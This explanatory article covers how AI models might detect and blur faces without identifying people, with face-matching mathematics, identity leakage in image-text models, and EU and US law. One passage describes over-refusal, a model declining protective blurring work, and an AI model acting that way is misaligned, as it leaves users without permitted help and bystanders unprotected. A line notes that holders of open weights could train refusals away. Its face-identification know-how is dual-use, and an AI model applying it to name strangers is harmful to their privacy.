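# Training AI models to locate and shield people without identifying them

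## What does it mean to find a person without identifying them?

Anonymising a photograph means altering it so that nobody can reasonably work out who the people in it are. This mostly involves blurring or covering faces, which a person or a program has to find first. General-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures can now find some of them. Many of these models can also name people from their faces, because the training that teaches them what a face looks like also shows them whose face it is. The question is whether developers can train a model to find and shield people reliably while declining to say who they are, and what evidence would show that they had succeeded.

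Suppose a user has a photograph of a street protest, with about two hundred visible faces in it, and puts five requests to a model:

- Blur every face.
- Blur everyone except me. (The user supplies a photo of themselves.)
- Blur Jane Doe.
- Is the woman with the megaphone the same person as the woman in this other photo?
- Who is the man on the left?

Three of these requests are meant to hide people and two are meant to reveal who they are, but the skills they require don't divide the same way.

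Blurring every face in an image requires only **detection**, also called localisation, which means finding where a person or face is, usually as a box or a pixel mask, without identifying the person. A detector needs only general information about what faces look like, not information about any particular face. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that some government agencies already use detection to obscure faces before they release footage. Many bans on government face recognition exempt detection for that reason, on condition that the agency keeps no information about the faces.

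If the protest is on video, the blur also has to follow each face from one frame to the next, which is called **tracking**. A program can often track a face by its position and movement alone. But when a protester walks behind a van and comes out the other side, the program can only tell that this is the same person by comparing appearances. EFF uses the term "face tracking" only for the kind that compares appearances, where a system follows a particular person through the area that a set of cameras covers. A blurring tool doesn't need to do this, because it can treat whoever comes out from behind the van as a new face and blur it.

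To blur everyone except the user, a program must compare the supplied photo with each of the two hundred faces and leave the matching one clear. Each comparison is a **verification**, or one-to-one match, which checks whether two samples belong to the same person. The question about the woman with the megaphone is also a verification. A system can establish that two pictures show the same person without knowing who that person is. But the program relies on the user's claim that the supplied photo shows them. Someone could upload a picture of a neighbour instead, and the one clear face in the result would show where the neighbour stood in the crowd.

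"Blur Jane Doe" gives a name but no photo of her, so the model has to connect the name to a face. This is **identification**, which means establishing which particular person someone is, by name or by a match against a set of known people. Although the purpose is protective, this takes the same skill as answering the question about the man on the left. The blurred patch also shows which protester she is, at least to a user who still has the original. In many cases the model can avoid identifying her. If the user can point to Jane Doe in the picture, detection is enough, and if the user has a photo of her, verification is enough.

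Finding "the man on the left" also involves **attribute inference**, which means estimating a characteristic such as age, sex or expression from how someone looks, without establishing who they are. Some protective requests, such as "blur all the children", depend on it. The US standards agency NIST treats it separately from identity. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* puts tests of identity in one programme and tests of image analysis in another.

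Usage outside NIST is much less consistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of "facial recognition technology". Some bodies use the term to cover detection and attribute inference, while others use it only for matching identities. The law also has its own definitions of biometric data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Facial recognition* (2019) makes what is probably the most useful distinction for the protest photo, between a system's task and the purpose it is used for. Identification is a task, while shielding Jane Doe and finding her are both purposes.

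### How software matches faces

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face, crops it, perhaps turns it upright, and resizes it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. The feature extractor is a neural network that turns this image into an **embedding**, a list of numbers computed so that images of the same person give similar lists. The comparator takes two embeddings and returns a number measuring their similarity.

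The middle step does the hard work, and Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, gave an early and clear account of how a network learns it. They trained on sets of three pictures: an anchor *a*, a second picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing *f* for the network, training pushes towards

$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

Two pictures of the same person should end up closer together than either is to a picture of a stranger, by at least a margin α, set at 0.2. The training data contained between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. Training requires knowing which pictures belong to the same person, but it doesn't require names. The finished network also works on people who appear nowhere in the training data, which makes embeddings useful for finding one ordinary person in a crowd, for good or harmful purposes.

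The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *x* and *y*:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity, S, runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the embedding of the user's reference photo is (0.6, 0.8) and one protester's is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For another protester, whose embedding is (0.8, −0.6), S = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

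Somebody then has to choose the **threshold**, the score above which the system reports a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system with embeddings of 512 numbers, uses 0.35. An example threshold from Schroff and colleagues works out to a cosine of 0.45. These figures do not carry over from one system to another, and the National Academies warn against reading any such score as a probability or a "percentage match". A low score does not prove that two people are different, since a blurred photo of the right person can also score low. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

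Verification compares one score with the threshold, while identification repeats the scoring for many people. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes a program that scores the unknown face against every entry in a gallery of known people and takes the highest score. If that score clears the threshold, the program returns the identity attached to the entry. Otherwise it returns "not recognized". The name comes from the label in the gallery, not from the embedding. *ScoreShield* (2026) notes that verification, identification and clustering (sorting photos by person, with or without names) all use the same similarity scores. So a tool that can blur everyone except the user needs little more than a gallery of named faces to identify the whole crowd.

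The two tasks do differ in how they go wrong. Take a false match rate of one in a million, which Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives as the default in NIST's one-to-one tests. It means that out of a million comparisons between different people, one wrongly clears the threshold. Now search for the man on the left in a gallery of a million people that does not include him. The search makes a million comparisons, so on average it produces one false match. The chance of at least one follows from a formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, where FMR is the false match rate and N the size of the gallery:

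$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N = 1-(1-0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

About 63% of such searches return at least one wrong person, and some return several, which is how the average comes to one.

Blurring everyone in the protest photo except the user takes only about two hundred comparisons. If the matcher wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, the program would leave a stranger's face clear in roughly one such photo out of 5,000. Daugman calculates in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* that a weaker matcher, which wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, has an 18% chance of at least one false match over 200 comparisons and an 86% chance over 2,000. With that matcher, there would be an 18% chance that the protest photo is published with at least one bystander unblurred.

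The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but neither assumption is quite true. Siblings score high against each other, and false match rates vary between demographic groups. NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not simply repeat the same comparison across the gallery, and some of these keep false matches steady as the gallery grows.

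False matches give people little protection against being identified. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots when the person was in it. Those were posed photos, and accuracy falls sharply with the angles, shadows and blur of a street scene. But police investigators usually run such searches with no similarity threshold and look through a ranked list of candidates. A list with one right name and nineteen wrong ones still gives them a lead, and it may bring the other nineteen people under suspicion.

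### What a vision-language model does differently

A **vision-language model** (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors* (2025) describes the design of one open model, LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a trained projection converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and question together. This design has no separate detector, gallery or threshold. When a user asks where the faces are, the model writes their coordinates as text, like any other answer. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for the company's Claude models, describes such coordinates as approximate and adds that Claude cannot edit images. If Claude supplies the boxes for the protest photo, a second program has to blur the faces, and a box that is slightly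 off leaves part of a face showing.

VLMs learn people's names as a by-product of training. Developers typically pre-train them on billions of image-text pairs (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, *VLMs Need Words*, 2026). If thousands of photos of a senator have captions with the senator's name, the model will learn to match the name to the face. OpenAI noticed this early with CLIP, a model it had trained to match images with their captions. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports that, when shown photos of celebrities, CLIP picked the right name from a list of 100 59.2% of the time, and from a list of 1,000 43.3% of the time, although nobody had given it a face recognition dataset. Current models can name public figures without a list, though they sometimes rely on the scene rather than the face (Bao, Gao and colleagues, *Mandela-Bench*, 2026). Shahgir and colleagues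 report that one recent open model, InternVL3.5, failed to recognise most of the celebrities they tried. A model can't learn this way to name someone whom no caption has named, which presumably describes most people at a protest.

Open VLMs have been much worse than dedicated software at comparing two strangers' faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed models pairs of faces and asked whether both images were of the same person. The best VLM averaged 81.1% across six test sets, where guessing gives 50%, and a dedicated face recognition model averaged 97.3%. Dataset licences kept commercial models out of the comparison, and newer models may well do better. Shahgir and colleagues gave models a reference face and four candidates. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 83.9% of the time when the faces belonged to celebrities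 it knew, but only 65.7% when they belonged to invented people. They attribute the gap to the model turning a familiar face into a name and then matching names. The test was narrow, since all the faces were AI-generated images of East Asian men. If the explanation holds, verification and identification are harder to separate in a VLM than in a conventional matcher, because the model may silently work out who someone is even when asked only whether two images show the same person.

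**Fine-tuning** continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift its behaviour towards them. *FaceLLM* (2025) fine-tuned InternVL3, a general VLM, on images of faces with questions and answers about them. The resulting model averaged 74.0% in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's same-person test, against 72.1% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3. The gain is small, but it suggests that teaching a model to describe faces can also make it slightly better at telling them apart. Developers can also use fine-tuning to teach **refusal**, with examples in which a user asks for a name and the model declines to give one. Claude, a deployed model, refuses to name people in images, according to Anthropic. Refusal only describes a model's output, so a model that declines to name the senator may still have learned the name.

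### Two things to measure

Any test of such a model therefore has two parts. The first measures how well the model does the protective task, which for the protest photo means finding all two hundred faces, including the small ones at the back and those half hidden behind a placard. The second measures whether the model declines the identifying task, usually by its refusal rate, the share of requests of a given kind that it declines.

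Success at one part means little without the other. A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate on "who is the man on the left?" but fails the first part completely, because it also won't blur the faces. Refusing a request the model should have carried out is called **over-refusal**. Here it can harm the people in the photo, because the user may post it unblurred. A model that complies with every request might blur faces well but also name anyone it can.

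"Blur Jane Doe" is harder to score because a refusal counts as a success if the tester treats the request as identifying, and as a failure if the tester treats it as protective. The tester has to decide which it is before running the test, and also whether a model should get credit for asking the user to point out which person she is.

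## What does the law on purpose limitation say about finding and identifying people?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls the use of personal data largely by tying it to a purpose. It binds the **controller**, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) treats these as separate duties, to specify a purpose in advance and to keep later uses compatible with it. Together they are the law's main answer to **function creep**, the gradual use of data or a system for purposes that nobody announced at the start. The idea is older than the GDPR, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024),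 in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, find a similar rule in privacy principles from 1973.

A controller may still change its purpose. If the people concerned have not consented to the new use and no specific law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to weigh five factors: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, stresses that this is only a compatibility test, not a legal ground for processing.

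Suppose a charity runs a website where activists upload protest photos for blurring, and it wants to keep the uploads to train a better face detector. It has a reasonable case, because the new purpose is close to the old one and would do little harm to the people in the crowd if the charity stored the photos securely. Selling the same photos to a face search company would fail on almost every factor. The photos may reveal political opinions, the people in them have no relationship with the buyer, and some of them could lose their jobs. Most cases are less clear than these. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the test's criteria somewhat "insubstantial and arbitrary" and object that controllers apply the test to themselves.

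### When a face becomes biometric data

A recognisable face in a photo is personal data, and the GDPR's definition of processing covers nearly anything a program can do with it, including altering or erasing it. So a company that blurs faces is processing personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so. (A private person editing photos for purely personal use is exempt, but generally not one who publishes them to the world.)

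The GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data. Article 4(14) defines these as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds that a photograph counts as biometric data only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication.

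Blurring every face in the protest photo probably falls outside the biometric rules, because detecting faces doesn't compute anything that distinguishes one protester from another. The charity still has its ordinary duties under the GDPR, but the biometric rules would not require it to get explicit consent from two hundred people.

"Blur everyone except me" is harder, because the program has to compute an embedding of every face to find the user's. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, discussed a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the system must scan all the other guests to find them, so the EDPB concludes that the hotel needs those guests' consent too. By that reasoning, a tool that leaves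 one face clear would need the consent of everyone else it scans, even though it blurs them.

The instruction "Blur Jane Doe" falls under Article 9 despite its protective motive, because the program's immediate purpose is to establish which face is hers. The GDPR therefore roughly separates detection from verification and identification.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mostly by their intended use. It defines **biometric identification** as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with biometric data stored in a database. **Biometric verification** compares a person's biometric data one-to-one with data they provided earlier. A face detector locates faces without making either comparison.

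These definitions fit a conventional matcher much better than a vision-language model (VLM), because a VLM that names a senator from her face has no gallery to search. The Act's wording does not settle whether the model's weights count as a database. A regulator might argue that they serve the same function. A developer could reply that a database contains entries that somebody can look up and delete, while weights do not.

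Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. It also bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority, which can come afterwards only in urgent cases. So police could not normally use live face recognition to list who attended a demonstration.

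They could still search a recording for the faces afterwards. The Act classes this kind of remote identification as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. It exempts verification done only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics is also high-risk, so "blur all the children" could conceivably qualify. However, the Act exempts sorting that is a strictly necessary, ancillary part of another commercial service.

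The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved measures to simplify the Act in June 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these measures postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes face search.

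### The dispute over what counts as personal data

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. Under the Commission's text, information would not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A company that handled cropped faces for a blurring tool but could not name anyone might have argued that the crops were not personal data in its hands, in which case purpose limitation would not have applied to them.

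The data protection authorities objected. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes their joint opinion that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, sided with the authorities and kept the existing definition when it agreed its position in October 2026. According to a Council document, a new Article 29a would instead move the existing test of whether a person is identifiable, by "means reasonably likely to be used", from the preamble into the binding text.

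None of this is law yet. When White reported on 22 October, Parliament had not settled its position, and negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did. The Austrian privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament on the GDPR and online privacy rules in its *Ranking*.

The package would also loosen the rules on biometric verification. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the authorities welcomed an exception for authentication with tools under the individual's sole control. Agence Europe describes a later Council draft that would allow verification only where necessary and proportionate, and with safeguards. An exception like this suits someone unlocking their own phone, but it would probably not help with "blur everyone except me", since the strangers in the crowd don't control the tool.

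### The American contrast

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and the most important face recognition cases arise under a state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). BIPA requires a company that collects a "biometric identifier", such as a scan of face geometry, to tell people in writing why and for how long it is collecting it, and to get their written authorisation.

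Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but its Tag Suggestions feature processed photos of him that his friends uploaded. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the feature computed an embedding of each face, which Facebook called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had switched on face recognition. Facebook deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it matched.

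The trial court had ruled for Facebook because nobody could get consent from every stranger in every photo. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, since BIPA protects "a person" as well as a customer, but it still ruled for Facebook because of the meaning of "identifier". It held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and that on the evidence before it a face signature could not. The evidence was mainly a declaration by a Facebook product manager, who stated that nobody could reverse-engineer the signatures and that non-users remained anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that signatures could predict age and gender. The court answered that knowing someone's gender only halves the pool of candidates, and noted that the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

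The finding that a face signature "cannot identify" is best read as a finding about how Facebook handled signatures, since the same feature used them to recognise consenting users. Zellmer's signature could not identify him because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with and deleted the signature within a fraction of a second. A company that stored such signatures, or kept a gallery of non-users, would have a much weaker defence. The court limited its ruling to the record and left open whether creating a signature for an instant counts as collecting it. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a federal court based in California is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts may decline to follow it.

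BIPA also differs from the GDPR in how much a company's purpose matters. In a 2020 case that the Ninth Circuit relied on, Apple argued that it did not use its face scans to identify anyone. The trial judge held that BIPA applies if the scans *could* identify someone, so a lack of intent to identify people is no defence. A higher court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. Under the GDPR, whether Article 9 applies depends on the purpose of the processing. On the EDPB's hotel reasoning, Facebook would probably have needed Zellmer's consent, because it scanned his face to find out whether he was someone it knew.

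The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum comes closer to enforcing purpose limitation. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which had a feature that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company misled many users about whether they had a choice over this feature, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. People had uploaded their photos to store them, but Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from them to train face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had left, the face embeddings it had made without express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

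The last of these is unusual because it treats the model as a product of the misuse. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with most of what it had gained from them. But the order rested on a law against deceiving consumers, so the FTC would have had a much weaker case if Everalbum had been candid about its plans from the start.

### A general model has no single purpose

The systems in all these cases were built for a specific job. But a developer trains a general VLM to answer questions about images, a purpose so broad that it excludes almost nothing. The same model can receive "blur every face" and "who is the man on the left?" within a minute. The user's purpose differs from the developer's, and each may be a controller for a different part of the processing.

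Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that purpose limitation should apply to trained models as well as to data. In their example, a hospital research group trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from voice recordings that patients gave for medical research. If training has made the patients' data anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model, and the group can sell it to an insurer. The GDPR applies again only when the insurer runs the model on an applicant, who may have to consent or go without insurance. The model can therefore harm applicants who were never in the training data.

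Under their proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. The restriction would also bind anyone who obtains the model, even if it is open source. Before training, developers would assess the model's possible harmful uses, intended or not. If they found high-risk ones, they would have to register the model in a public database, and a regulator could refuse permission to publish its weights. The regulator could instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and admits only users with compatible purposes.

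The proposal is easy to apply to the charity's face detector, which may be used for blurring because people uploaded its training photos for that purpose. It is much less clear how the proposal would apply to a VLM trained on billions of captioned images. People posted those images to report news, sell houses or show off a baby, and hardly any did so to help build a general model. Taken literally, the proposal would make most current VLMs unlawful, but it would constrain very little if regulators accepted "general assistance" as a compatible purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most earlier writers found purpose limitation incompatible with open-ended data mining. They reply that people will share data more willingly if they trust that it will be used only for its original purpose. That seems right for patients volunteering for a study, but it has less force for bystanders in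 a news photo, because nobody asked them to share anything.

The rule could also block reuse that would protect people. A detector trained on shop camera footage to count customers might be very good at finding small or half-hidden faces, but a newspaper could not use it to blur the faces in a crowd photo.

Enforcement is also a problem. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) examines the conditions that companies already attach to their models, and argues that preventing misuse by technical means is extremely difficult. Once a developer releases the weights, nobody can reliably stop others from modifying the model for harmful ends. Hosting the model instead would help, but a host that admits a user for photo editing still has to deal with whatever that user types. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's design is also unfinished. A University of Oxford page about the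 project lists the criteria for registering and restricting models among the things still to be developed.

### When a trained model is itself personal data

The proposal assumes that lawyers do not usually treat a model's weights as personal data. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) questioned this because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) partly agrees. It says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and leaves national authorities to judge each model.

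A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set cannot count as anonymous. The EDPB's examples include a model fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice.

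A vision-language model that names a senator from a photograph would have trouble with purpose limitation, because querying it reveals personal data from its training set. If the model is not anonymous, storing and running it may itself count as processing personal data, which requires a justified purpose.

The opinion also covers models built on unlawfully processed data. A company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate check for this. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before deployment, the EDPB considers that the earlier illegality should not affect its later use. This is much more lenient than the Everalbum order, and it leaves open the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, in which an anonymous model is no longer bound to its original purpose.

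The EDPB's test protects people whose data went into training, but a face matcher also works on strangers. A developer might prove that nobody can recover training photos from the model, so that it counts as anonymous under the test, while a user with a gallery of named faces could still use it to identify people in a crowd. The GDPR would apply to the user's search, but not to the model's existence or sale. The opinion also sets aside the compatibility test, the rules on sensitive data and the duty of data protection by design, noting only that they may matter, although these provisions bear most directly on whether a model may find people but not name them.

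### What a developer would have to show

Under the GDPR, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A developer in Europe offering a model for shielding people would first need a purpose narrower than "image understanding", and evidence that the training photos were collected for a compatible purpose. The audit catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, requires developers who rely on consent to document that the model uses the data only for the authorised purpose, and what prevents its outputs from disclosing training data.

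Many developers rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent. The EDPB then requires that the interest be real and clearly stated, that the processing be necessary to pursue it, and that the interests of the people affected not outweigh it. Necessity may be the hardest requirement for a general model to meet, because the developer should use a less intrusive method if one would serve the same interest. A developer would therefore have to explain why blurring people requires a model that can also recognise them, when designs without that ability are available.

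Trained refusal can probably count as a technical safeguard, although no provision of the GDPR or the AI Act mentions it by name. Article 25 of the GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", judged by the state of the art, the cost and the risk, and does not exclude behaviour that a model has learned. The EDPB's examples of measures for deployed generative models include output filters, which do a similar job from outside the model. A refusal that works most of the time would therefore carry some weight in the balancing test and in assessing whether a new purpose is compatible with an old one.

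A model's refusal to identify people counts for less where the legal test is what is possible. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer must provide evidence that it resists attack, and a model that identifies people once the user rephrases the question would not meet that standard. Under the American reading of BIPA, a company that stores face embeddings gains nothing from a model that declines to use them. Refusal also cannot fix a fault in how the developer obtained the training photos, which is why Everalbum had to delete its models rather than just switch off a feature.

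The Digital Omnibus might give refusal a more definite role. Under the Council draft that Agence Europe describes, a developer who finds sensitive data in a model and cannot erase them without disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, would have to protect them "against any further processing or any processing for other purposes". Training the model to refuse would be an obvious way to attempt this. A company that keeps the model on its own servers could test and monitor the refusals and fix them when they failed. If it published the weights, it could not do this for other people's copies, and anyone with a copy could train the model to stop refusing.

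## Can a model locate people without being able to recognise them?

A program that learns only to draw boxes around faces can find all two hundred in the protest photo without being able to name anyone. A general VLM is different because it uses one image encoder for every task, and that encoder usually learned from captions that contain names. A developer who wants a VLM only to find faces can try to train the encoder to discard identity information, or can leave the model unchanged and control what it sees and what it can return.

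### What each kind of training rewards

A dedicated face detector learns from pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around every face. For each candidate region of the picture, the network outputs a score for "face" and four numbers for the position of the box. Its training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is roughly

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{face}} + L_{\text{box}}$$

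The first term of the detector's loss penalises mistaking a face for background or the reverse, and the second penalises boxes in the wrong place. The annotations don't record which faces belong to the same person, so the loss is the same whether or not the detector can tell two protesters apart.

CLIP-style training has a different objective. The network sees a batch of images and captions and learns to match each image with its own caption rather than with anyone else's. For image *i* the loss is

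$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,c_j)}}$$

where *s* is the scaled cosine similarity between an image *x* and a caption *c*. Suppose a batch contains portraits of two senators at identical lecterns, and the captions differ only in the senators' names. If the encoder gives both portraits the same embedding, the best it can do is split the probability evenly between the two captions, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each. The loss can approach zero only if the network tells the two faces apart and connects each to its name. So this training rewards face recognition whenever captions contain names.

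The detector's loss neither rewards nor penalises encoding identity. To draw a box around a face half hidden behind a placard, the network has to detect eyes, skin, hairline and jaw, all of which differ between people. Its later layers may discard those differences, but training doesn't require this. Somebody with the detector's weights could train a small classifier on its internal features and might well identify people better than chance. The detector's ordinary output, a list of boxes, contains no such information, so the risk comes from access to the network itself.

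Meta's open segmentation model SAM 3 offers some indirect evidence. It finds objects that match a short phrase, outlines them and follows them through a video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) write in *SAM 3* that its detector needs to be "identity agnostic", while its tracker has to keep individual objects apart. ("Identity" here means which object it is, not its name.) Both parts use the same image encoder, which Meta froze after training the detector and before training the tracker. The features used for detection therefore also held enough detail about appearance to help follow one person among several. This is only weak evidence about faces, because clothing and position provide much of the information needed to follow someone in a short clip, and the encoder had already learned to align images with text before it learned detection.

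### What image-text models learn about faces

By 2021, CLIP was known to be able to name celebrities. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) investigated how many captioned photos of a person such a model needs to be able to name them. For each person, they used up to 30 photos and a list of 1,000 names that included the right one. They put every name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of [name]", and recorded which name the model matched to the photos most often for each template. If it was the right name for at least one template, they concluded that the training data had included captioned photos of that person. A model that picked a name at random for each template would pass this test about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 0.02).

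In a controlled experiment, researchers trained CLIP models on about 2.8 million captioned images, including photos of 100 celebrities but none of another 100. They then tested whether the models revealed who was in the training data. With 75 captioned photos of each included person, the test picked out more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those left out. With ten photos each, it still picked out about two thirds. With a single photo each, it picked out 24.9% for one of the models. One captioned picture among millions is therefore sometimes enough for a model to recognise someone, which matters for a protester who has been named under a photo in a local newspaper.

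Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested existing models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images from the web. Among people who appeared in the dataset fewer than 300 times, the test picked out more than 69%, and the rate was highest for the largest model. The test produced no false positives, but that means little because they could find only eight celebrities who were absent from the dataset.

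*Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) repeated the test on a larger and more diverse group of about 7,000 people who appeared in the training data and 1,000 who did not. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the absent people, the test correctly flagged 45% to 55% of those present, depending on the model. The original figures therefore somewhat overstated how well the test works, but the conclusion still holds.

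In a harder task, the tester had only the photos, not the person's name. Choosing from about a million names, the tester could name roughly a third of the people with very high precision. A model not built for face recognition can therefore work as a face recognition system, at least for people with some public profile.

Webster and Furon found that some models still connected names to faces even though they were trained on DataComp, a web dataset whose creators blurred faces to protect privacy. They conclude that the blurring was probably too weak. Hair, build and clothing, which stay visible when a face is blurred, may also have helped the models learn to identify people.

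DataComp's captions contained many names. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the web collection behind it, searched captions and the text inside images for the names of 48,000 well-known people and found 45,829 of them in about 113,000 samples. That averages two or three samples per name, but the distribution is very uneven, and Donald Trump was mentioned more than twice as often as anyone else. Many people at a protest will have no captioned photos, but a developer has no practical way of knowing which ones.

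Many VLMs use an image encoder trained in this way, so the language model receives features that contain identity information whether the user asks for a bounding box or a name. Fine-tuning the model to answer only with boxes changes its answers but may not remove that information from the features.

### Training identity out of an encoder

Developers can add a penalty for identity to the training objective. **Adversarial training** of this kind uses three networks: an encoder *E* that processes the image, a task head *T* that does the wanted job, and an adversary *A* that learns to identify people from whatever the encoder produces. The objective is

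$$\min_{E,T}\;\max_{A}\;\Big[L_{\text{task}}\big(T(E(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{id}}\big(A(E(x)),s\big)\Big]$$

*x* is the image, *y* the right answer to the task (the boxes, say) and *s* the identity of the person shown. *L*<sub>id</sub> is the adversary's error. Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises the whole expression by making its error small, while the encoder minimises it by making that error large. The weight λ sets how much task accuracy the developer will give up for privacy.

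In practice, the networks take turns training. Suppose λ is 0.5, the task loss is 0.3, and the adversary identifies people easily, with a loss of 0.5. The expression equals 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The encoder then learns to blur facial detail, which raises the task loss to 0.4 but the adversary's loss to 2.0, so the expression falls to 0.4 − 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.6. Next, the adversary trains on the blurred images, learns to identify people by their hairstyles, and cuts its loss to 0.9. The expression rises to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.05, only 0.1 below where it started, and the encoder next has to learn to obscure hair.

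Researchers have mostly tried this on action recognition, with home cameras in mind. A camera that calls for help when someone falls doesn't need to identify them. In *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection*, Ren, Lee and Ryoo (2018) trained a network to repaint the faces in each video frame. They trained it jointly with an action detector and a face classifier, which served as the adversary. A third term in the training objective kept each new face close to the original in pose and brightness.

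On a set of videos of everyday actions, the action detector scored 56.85 out of 100 with the original faces and 52.32 with the repainted ones. Covering the faces completely lowered the score to 38.86, because actions such as drinking or playing the harmonica happen at the mouth. The face classifier's accuracy at telling whether two pictures showed the same person fell from 94.75% on original faces to 66.95% on repainted ones; guessing would give 50%. Ten human participants could still name about 20% of the repainted celebrities they knew.

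Ren and colleagues found that the repainting network gave the same person much the same new face each time, although nothing in the objective rewarded this. They suggest that it was recognising the person and then systematically changing the face. If so, the network had learned to recognise individuals in order to hide their identities, which is a problem for anyone hoping to separate locating people from recognising them. The adversarial objective removes identity from a network's output, but not necessarily from the network itself. A consistent false face also works as a pseudonym, since a viewer could follow one person from video to video without knowing who they were.

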